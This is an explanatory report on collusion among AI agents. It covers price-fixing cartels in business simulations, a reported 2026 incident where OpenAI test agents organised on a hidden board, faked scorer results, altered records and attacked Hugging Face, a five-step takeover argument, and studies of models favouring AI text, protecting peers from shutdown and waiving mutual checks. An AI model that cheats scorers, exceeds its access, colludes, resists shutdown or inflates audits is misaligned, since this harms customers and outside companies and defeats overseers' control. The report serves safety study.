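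According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces during the runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a plan to divide up the products.

### What changed when Anthropic removed some training

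Anthropic has some evidence about what causes this behaviour. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, but left this training out for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic dropped the training after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no case of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct, such as lying about refunds, that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had shown. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price.

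When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often cited ethics. An agent that refuses only because it might be caught could behave differently when nobody is watching.

The decline in price-fixing is also hard to attribute to the training alone. Opus 4.8 was a much worse trader than Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted wholesale prices about twice as high, so it may have colluded less partly because it did most things worse. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of Anthropic's safety report, suggests that dropping the training probably also made the model easier to manipulate with hidden instructions.

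Collusion rose again with the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to make deals, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than twice as high. Twelve runs per model are too few to measure the difference precisely, but they are enough to show that price-fixing continued after Opus 4.8.

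### Markets with sellers from different companies

Most of these experiments use copies of one model as all the sellers, but real competitors may buy their models from different suppliers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested what happens when they do. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. They used the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and the Chinese company DeepSeek, each set to the least reasoning it allowed. Lee ran eleven combinations of models 20 times each.

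The market works like the one Fish and colleagues used, but with four sellers the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller also has a stronger reason to undercut the others. If three sellers hold the monopoly price and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, while each rival's falls to 0.08.

The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds. Buyers' benefit rises as the profit gain falls, from 0 at the monopoly price to 1 at the competitive price. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

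| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Buyers' benefit | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 16 |
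| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 5 |

Profits were sometimes low because prices were too high. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many buyers bought nothing, which hurt both sellers and buyers. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit, yet the agents described the result in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. These prices were mistakes, since even a cartel would have earned more by charging less.

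Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were combined mattered more. Gemini and Claude together kept prices higher, relative to the competitive level, than in either DeepSeek market, and came very close to the monopoly outcome. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the single-model average. The results for individual pairs are suggestive at best, since none remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

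Gemini usually led on price. It opened at 3.00 in every run, before it had seen any rival's price, while Claude always opened at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds until Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. Markets with Gemini started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher prices. Part of the high price therefore came from Gemini's high opening price rather than from coordination, although the agents did respond to one another as prices fell.

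Leading prices upward was less profitable than following. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference left each DeepSeek seller with a profit gain of 0.87 and each Gemini seller with 0.59. Across the pairs, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Lee concludes that regulators who look for the seller that raised the price may find one that gained little from it.

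The followers kept their advantage because the leaders rarely retaliated. After round 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 18 per cent of the time. A seller could probably have gained much more by cutting its price further, but agents that had almost stopped changing their prices were unlikely to discover this. The Q-learning programs may have kept prices high for much the same reason.

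### Offers of a secret advantage

In the pricing games, agents came up with collusion themselves or drifted into high prices. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* tests whether agents will accept tools for colluding when someone else offers them. It uses two four-player games rather than a market. One is a card game about bluffing, and the other is a contest to gather apples while keeping a shared river clean. Each agent could accept a private message channel or a set of secret hints. An agent that accepted then chose a partner, who also had to agree.

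The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted the offer at least 98 per cent of the time, often while acknowledging that the tool was unfair. In games with four of the smaller models, the partners then coordinated against the other players, whose scores fell behind.

Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the standard offer. When the researchers described the same tools in neutral words, Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent, while Claude accepted the channel 100 per cent of the time and the hints 49 per cent. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer. Refusal therefore depended on the wording rather than on what the tools did. A warning about unfairness led only a few models to refuse, while a warning that raised explicit ethical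 concerns reduced acceptance more widely.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals are also weak evidence that it can recognise collusion, because it turned down even fair tools that every player could use. Qwen accepted the fair tools and rejected the unfair ones. But a partner that refuses can block an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints but chose Claude as its partner 97 per cent of the time, so only 3 per cent of its alliances went ahead.

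### How far the results carry over to real markets

Real owners want profit, so an instruction to maximise it is realistic. A threat to shut down the losers is less realistic, but Fish and colleagues and Lee both got high prices without one. When the secret-tool study removed its instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still accepted the channel every time. The eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did not change their answers. Pressure to win encourages some models to collude but is not always necessary.

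Later work has addressed several other objections to the original experiment. Lee doubled the number of sellers and put different models in the same market, and Anthropic tested up to eight sellers. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when one agent had the cautious prompt and its rival had the undercutting one. In the last case the undercutting agent earned more, which gives an owner a reason to prefer the more competitive prompt. These results don't show that high prices would persist among dozens of sellers, and Lee's market with four different models was close to competitive.

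Leaving the law out of the prompt seems to matter less than one might expect. Opus 5 brought up the Sherman Act unprompted and still proposed price floors later. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that a ban in the prompt alone did not reduce collusion. A real company could add penalties and human checks, but an agent that colludes without sending messages may leave little for reviewers to find.

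The most serious limitation of the pricing experiments remains that their customers are simulated by a formula that turns prices into sales. Real customers may search elsewhere, wait for a discount or stay loyal to a shop, and any of these could make high prices easier or harder to keep. The agents may also behave differently because they recognise a simulation. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in one and could then justify price-fixing on the grounds that no real person would suffer.

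Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have already adopted generative AI pricing tools. Adoption is not evidence of collusion, and none of these experiments measures what real customers pay, whereas the study of German petrol stations did so for older software.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how long high prices would last. Fish et al. and Lee kept the same sellers throughout, so no newcomer could undercut them. In Lee's markets, two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling in most runs. Buyers did nearly as well as under competition when the other sellers were Claude or DeepSeek, but little better than under a monopoly when the others were Gemini.

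## The OpenAI agents that organised among themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI cooperated in a way the company had tried to prevent, unlike colluding pricing agents, whose owners usually share the profit. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This counts as explicit collusion at the expense of an outside company.

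The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three outside researchers used the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the week from 7 to 13 July. The transcripts record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. Two of the researchers work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

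### How impossible exercises created a common aim

The exercises came from a test called ExploitGym. Each one gives an agent a program, a known weakness in that program and a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agent has to retrieve the flag using only that weakness. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are unintentionally impossible, because the weakness does not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed on the board.

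Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and many of them probed a software service that all the agents shared, where they noticed traces of one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible left a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours the group had worked out the correct flag for any exercise. This was enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by the wrong route, and expected it to fail whatever it did next. The group spent the following days trying to disguise how its members had obtained their flags.

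This mistake gave the agents a common aim. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that was stuck, and one agent could pass without hurting another's result. Unlike a seller in a cartel, an agent on the board had nothing to gain by betraying the others. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that undercut its own price floor in the vending-machine contest, and they cooperated with the others. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The case is therefore good evidence that agents with compatible aims can organise themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether rivals could.

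The July board followed an earlier one. OpenAI traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file. By early July the agents' activity had crashed the shared service, and OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the service. Two days later, the agents had a new board. One internal team had seen message-board activity in late May. Staff who investigated an alert on 27 June had identified an improvised board but advised that the test did not need to stop. Anderson's account, in which the company cleared the board without detecting it, therefore needs some qualification, although the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents were doing.

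### From a message board to an organisation

About ten hours after the new board appeared, a second agent with the same exercise as the founder joined it. The newcomer had a much larger budget, so it could work for longer before its run ended. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer took over much of the coordination. It reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything."

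The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work traceable to the coordinator. Most of its assignments concerned ways to make a false solution look genuine. During this work and the later attack, the agents got past technical restrictions and altered some records of their own actions.

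In most of the messages, agents were helping one another rather than giving orders. Between 7 and 13 July, about 37,000 messages shared information or ideas, and about 19,000 asked questions or made requests. The investigators classed fewer than 4,000 as coordination. Agents with identical exercises formed teams, and others specialised in a particular problem or offered their skills in exchange for help.

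The agents also developed rules for managing what they shared. An agent could own a resource, tell others to wait with a "hold", or block a proposal with a "veto". In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how an earlier agent had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown, and put its copy in place when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

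Some conventions spread without anyone planning them. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long. Its correspondents began to use it, other agents copied the format, and mailboxes became common.

Finally, some agents began attaching digital signatures to important messages. Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one had admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and the board held 429 signed messages. A signature showed only that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed a name, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

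Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group got results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with far more time. The group did so partly because some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing.

### Agents that gave up their own task

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never learn how the scorer had responded. But it could arrange for information to reach the board afterwards, so that the rest of the group could learn this. Doing so risked spoiling the submission and did not benefit the agent. In other experiments, a failure would leave the agent's exercise permanently unusable. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to look for volunteers, preferably agents whose budgets had nearly run out.

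Early on, one agent volunteered to try something that might crash its run and promised to share the result. It never reported back, and within minutes other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Recruiters could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A agreed to an experiment, then asked for two more hours to work on its own exercise. Another agent replied that the agent was poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that KAM1196A should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead, and it appears to have done so.

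Other agents backed out. The agent that first proposed gathering information from the scorer prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission, but removed it minutes before the end. It had estimated the risk of ruining its submission at more than 10 per cent and saw little benefit in the result.

These sacrifices were often smaller than the agents' language suggests, because many volunteers believed that they had already failed or were about to run out of budget, and so had little to lose. One with a large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But agents also worked on other agents' problems while noting that it would not help their own task, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents using the group's discoveries without contributing.

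In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with one of the investigators, host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that earlier training might have rewarded agents jointly, so that helping another agent increased an agent's own reward. That would explain the behaviour without anything like altruism, but the investigation did not cover training.

### Why agents joined the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to understand the scorer, as some agents thought that private datasets there might show how similar tests were scored. On 10 July one of them found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and posted them to the board. Early the next day the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack, and hundreds dropped other work to do so. According to OpenAI, agents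 ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
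| Infrastructure or credentials the group could use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and these two motives were often hard to tell apart, but the count suggests that most agents joined because they thought the attack might help them pass. Only about a fifth mentioned helping the others, and a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

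Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. Cotra said in the interview that many saw a project under way that might be useful and joined it. This would help explain how participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent of the board within hours, since newcomers didn't need a plan or much persuasion once a few agents had made a breakthrough.

Most of the agents, including the leading coordinators, stopped running at the same moment in the early hours of 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process shut them down, but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. These events ended the attack, rather than any disagreement or change of mind among the agents. Over the following six days, agents broke into OpenAI's systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests, and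 the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

### Refusals and breakdowns

Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did.

A few agents did refuse. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers and called it "clearly unethical. We won't." Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. While the group was breaking into Hugging Face, one agent asked the board for consent to send a polite email to the owner of a restricted dataset hosted there. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of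 a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

None of the agents reported the group to a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, and others that they had no user to notify, although by then agents had internet access and could have sent an email. An agent that reported the group would also have exposed its own cheating, so experiments on whether models protect other models test their reluctance to report each other more directly.

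The group could also weaken an agent's scruples. One agent paused because the task did not authorise it to attack a real company. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The second agent had no authority to give permission, but the first treated its message as if it came from a principal.

Coordination often broke down. Agents ignored requests to pause, overwrote shared files and blocked one another's work. One announced a risky plan and promised to wait for vetoes, but allowed only about 40 seconds for them. Another declared, after a few system resets, that they followed a schedule, and told a whole team to prepare for the next one, which did not come as predicted. The agents corrected that error quickly because they could watch for the next reset, but they never corrected their much more damaging belief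 about the scorer, since no agent could report its result after submitting.

### Where the habit may have come from

OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns: cheating on tasks, persistence when a task looks impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The last two are specific to groups of agents.

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool. The company believes this habit generalised, so that models began to look for collaborators even without the tool. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which an agent left a note in a shared system and other agents realised they could use the system to communicate. Training then reinforced the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant,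 but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

If the agents had adopted goals from others, that would explain why they obeyed holds and assignments from strangers. OpenAI says its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with, and it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

This explanation fits the facts, but it rests on OpenAI's own retrospective review of its training. Testing it properly would require training a similar model without the multi-agent exercises and repeating the evaluation. Patel offers a simpler explanation for part of the behaviour. Because most of the agents were copies of one model with similar prompts, whatever persuaded one was likely to persuade the rest. The two explanations are compatible, since training could have given the model the disposition, which every copy would then have shared.

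Agents can cheat in this way without a group. On 8 May, before the agents had any message board, a single agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get around the block on internet access. The July case is therefore a weak example of safe agents forming an unsafe group, although the group clearly made the damage worse.

A British incident later in July raises the same issue. UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 10 of 122 test runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the attempts failed and, to the best of its knowledge, did no harm. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 was running without its cyber safeguards,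 and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The count alone doesn't show whether instances of Mythos 5 worked together or had the same tendency and acted on it separately.

### What the tests left out

OpenAI ran the July tests without many of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later built a new test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises. The instructions and software that surround its models in production could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. In its technical report, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and attributes the result to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

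The result suggests that customers are unlikely to see anything like the July incident in ordinary use. But it measures break-ins, and the reduction may not apply to cooperation. If it applied in full, there would have been about 12 agents on the board instead of 1,200. That might have been too few to sustain an organisation, though it might still have been enough to start one, since the July board began with a single note. AI companies also run large numbers of agents in training and research, often without the production set-up.

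OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company had improved its monitors with the incident in mind, so this is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of misconduct.

The outside investigation also has limits. It covered one week and left out the training in May and the break-in at OpenAI after 13 July. The investigators had six days on site, and their first set of transcripts included only about 30 per cent of the agents on the board, as Cotra told Dwarkesh Podcast. The final set accounted for over 90 per cent of the board's activity. OpenAI paid no fee but gave the investigators free computing credits, and they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove confidential material, and it limited direct quotations from agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk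 and colleagues say the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, with a few exceptions that they point out.

A more unusual problem is that an AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reading, because the transcripts were far too long for the three investigators. Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, so its summaries may make the agents look better organised or better intentioned than they were. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The total numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, but the findings about motives are less reliable.

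### Could such a group take over an AI company?

Cotra believes that a somewhat more capable group of this kind could come to control the company that built it. Her argument in the interview has roughly five steps:

1. Agents gain enough access to start further agents that no human has launched or is monitoring. Cotra calls this a rogue deployment. She thinks that agents will quite likely be capable of it within six months, unless security improves dramatically.
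2. The group interferes with the monitoring and investigations that might expose it.
3. It recruits each new model the company trains, by sending it messages or by corrupting its training data.
4. The company hands over more and more of its research to AI agents, so the group comes to direct the development of future models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which gives the group power outside the company.

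**Starting unmonitored agents.** The agents in the July study had fixed budgets and no permission to launch other agents, which is why recruiters had to search for volunteers. But 66 of the 100 agents in the motive count were interested in infrastructure or credentials that the group could use, so they were already seeking resources beyond their immediate needs. Agents also gained administrator access at OpenAI by 19 July, though Cotra does not know what it would have allowed them to do. Patel cites a Hugging Face report that the attackers had set up a fleet across 11 machines that restarted itself when parts were deleted. Setting up such a fleet is different from running new copies of a model, but the fleet is harder to remove than a message board. Of the five steps, this one has the most support in the case.

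**Avoiding detection.** The agents altered records to fool an automated scorer, not people. Searches of the transcripts found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans, and the agents that broke into OpenAI's cluster were so conspicuous that its security team soon noticed. But Cotra argues that the agents probably didn't focus on deceiving humans only because of what they happened to have read. She expects that they would have worked just as hard to deceive humans if the ExploitGym paper had said that humans check for cheating. This is plausible, because the agents had already spent days acting on a false belief they took from that paper. Researchers could test it by changing what the agents read, but OpenAI has cut off access to the research model, even for its own staff.

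**Recruiting later models.** This happened in a limited form. The founder handed its work to a successor, and agents that found the board after 13 July adopted the signature scheme. Cotra understands from OpenAI's report that agents running on a different model read the earlier messages and completed a project the first group had left unfinished. The agents' knowledge therefore outlasted them, but this is far from making new models loyal to a group, and corrupting their training data remains hypothetical.

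**Taking over the company's research.** The evidence on this is mixed. The investigators' dependence on Sol shows how much a company might soon have to trust AI accounts of what other AI systems have done. OpenAI also took nearly ten weeks from the first note in May to shut the activity down, even though some staff had seen signs of it. But once the company understood what was happening, it regained control. It disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and stopped all work on the research model. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The response seriously disrupted OpenAI's work, but the company was still able to carry it out, so the group had not become entrenched.

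The case offers no evidence about the step in which AI systems gain power outside the company. That step depends on how far governments come to rely on a few companies' models, and on whether anyone notices the earlier steps in time.

All five steps depend on motive. The agents wanted to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking lasting power, and Cotra herself says that they barely thought about humans. Her argument works without such an aim, because more computing power and less supervision would help with almost any difficult task, including cheating, but it does require a lasting purpose. An agent trying to pass a test has no further use for the group once its run is over, whereas a takeover of this kind would have to continue through several generations of models.

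Cotra suggests that a hidden group could drift towards preserving itself, as messages and habits that helped it survive spread among its members. OpenAI found that some agents in July stopped reasoning about their own task and began gathering access and information for the group, which is the closest the incident came to such a drift. One noticed the change and wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." But this happened within a few days, and nearly all the agents in the motive count still gave the scorer as a reason for joining the attack.

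## Models that favour, protect or excuse other models

Most of the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face thought it might help them pass a test, though about a fifth also mentioned helping other agents. An agent might also side with another AI system when it has nothing to gain. That would be a problem for any institution that uses AI to choose between human and AI work, audit AI systems or review their output.

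Researchers have found several behaviours in which a model seems to side with other AI systems, and these behaviours probably have different causes. A model may simply prefer the style of AI-written text, it may be disposed to protect other models from harm, or it may approve another agent's work because doing so has benefited it before.

### A shared taste for AI-written text

The best-known study of this preference is *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which Laurito and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had five language models write their own version of each. The same models then chose between the human version and an AI version of each item. Each pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to pick the first text and others the second.

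Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from the study's public data. On average across all writers and choosers, the models picked the AI version 78 per cent of the time for products, 63 per cent for films and 61 per cent for papers.

The AI versions might have been better, so these figures alone would not show a bias. The original study therefore asked people to judge the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people. They chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 55 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people. People's taste is an imperfect measure of quality, but these results make it hard to argue that the AI descriptions were plainly better.

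A model might also favour its own writing over that of other models. Żatuchin tested for this, adjusting for how popular each model's texts were with all the models and how often each model picked AI text. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the data make a preference of more than about 4 points unlikely. The models appear to share a preference for AI-written text in general. However, all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin has a business interest in the answer because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

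Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. He also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that rewriting competing answers in a single style reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

### Résumés that AI writes and AI screens

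People could miss out on jobs if hiring models prefer AI-written text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models produce new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. When the models compared the new versions with the originals, they strongly favoured the versions they had produced themselves. The researchers' measure of this bias, adjusted for the quality of the content, ranged from 67 to 82 per cent across the major models.

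They then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants whose résumés were written by the employer's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If 10 in every 100 self-written résumés reached the shortlist, about 12 to 16 in every 100 AI-written ones would. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

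It is less clear that an applicant needs to use the same model as the employer. DeepSeek-V3 preferred résumés it had written to those written by two other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference between models. Applicants who write their own résumés therefore seem to be at a greater disadvantage than those who use a different model from the employer's.

Neither study involves collusion, because each model would make the same choice whatever the others did. A shared preference can still do widespread harm, because an applicant who loses out at one employer will probably face the same preference at the next. Employers may also lose by rejecting better candidates. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17 to 63 per cent by telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or by having it vote alongside smaller models.

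Models used to grade other models also tend to favour those in their own family. Żatuchin reports that Awuni and colleagues found models raised the scores of others in their family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, though no model graded its own work. Philipp and colleagues, who used physicians as the standard for medical answers, found a similar advantage of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within Google's Gemma family. Using a grader from another company would avoid this advantage, but that grader might still prefer AI-written answers to human ones.

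### Protecting another model from shutdown

A model may also act to protect another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, reports that all eight models it tested sometimes did so, against their users' instructions. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes scenarios in which a model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain. The model has to evaluate a second model or manage the server that holds the second model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. If the first model does its job faithfully, the second will be shut down. Nobody asks the first model to prevent this, but it comes across documents about its past dealings with the second.

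The models inflated the other model's scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server. Some protected the other model only when they thought nobody was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the documents described a good working relationship. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. These rates are among the highest in the study, so they are a poor guide to how an average model behaves.

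Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the model deserved an appeal.

When the researchers varied the relationship between models, the models protected even partners that had been uncooperative in the past, but they protected trusted partners much more often. The presence of another model also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when another model was present and in 1 per cent when it was alone.

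One objection is that the experiment may have provoked the behaviour. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind examined earlier experiments in which models schemed to save themselves, and found that the scheming almost disappeared without prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also repeated the weight-copying scenario in two software packages that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights. This makes it less likely that the researchers' own software caused the result, although the company and the threatened model were still invented.

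The rates are also unstable. When other researchers repeated some of the tests on five of the models, they again found more protection for trusted partners, but Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points.

Companies increasingly use one agent to supervise another, and a supervisor may not report honestly if it knows that a bad report will get the other agent shut down. An open refusal like Claude's delays the audit, but the people in charge can see it and give the job to someone else. An inflated score is worse because those people may unknowingly keep a failing system in use. A supervisor can inflate a score without any agreement with the model it protects, so monitoring the messages between the two might not reveal it.

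### Two checkers and a rule they cannot follow

Agents may also excuse one another's work simply because they benefit from doing so. Shi and colleagues (2026) designed a task to study this, and Cahyono (2026) used it in *Sticky Collusion* to find out what ends the habit.

In this task, two agents called Alice and Bob each check a piece of code for bugs, exchange short messages about what they found, and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has seen the other's complete log, the record of everything the other did. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but a message can hold only 200, so neither agent can send a complete log and both must reject every time.

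The rewards favour accepting, because an agent earns 10 points for correctly judging whether the other's work is correct, and it usually is. Shi and colleagues found that both agents came to accept in 94 per cent of runs, across ten models. Sometimes the agents agreed on this openly. In Cahyono's study, one Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other runs, an agent privately decided that a summary was good enough.

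This is a fairly mild form of collusion. Two agents that should be checking each other both waive the check, to the detriment of whoever relies on it. But nobody could satisfy the rule they are waiving, and human inspectors might well waive it too. Cahyono considers the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation and is more concerned that the agents keep accepting after the reason for doing so has gone.

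### What ends the habit

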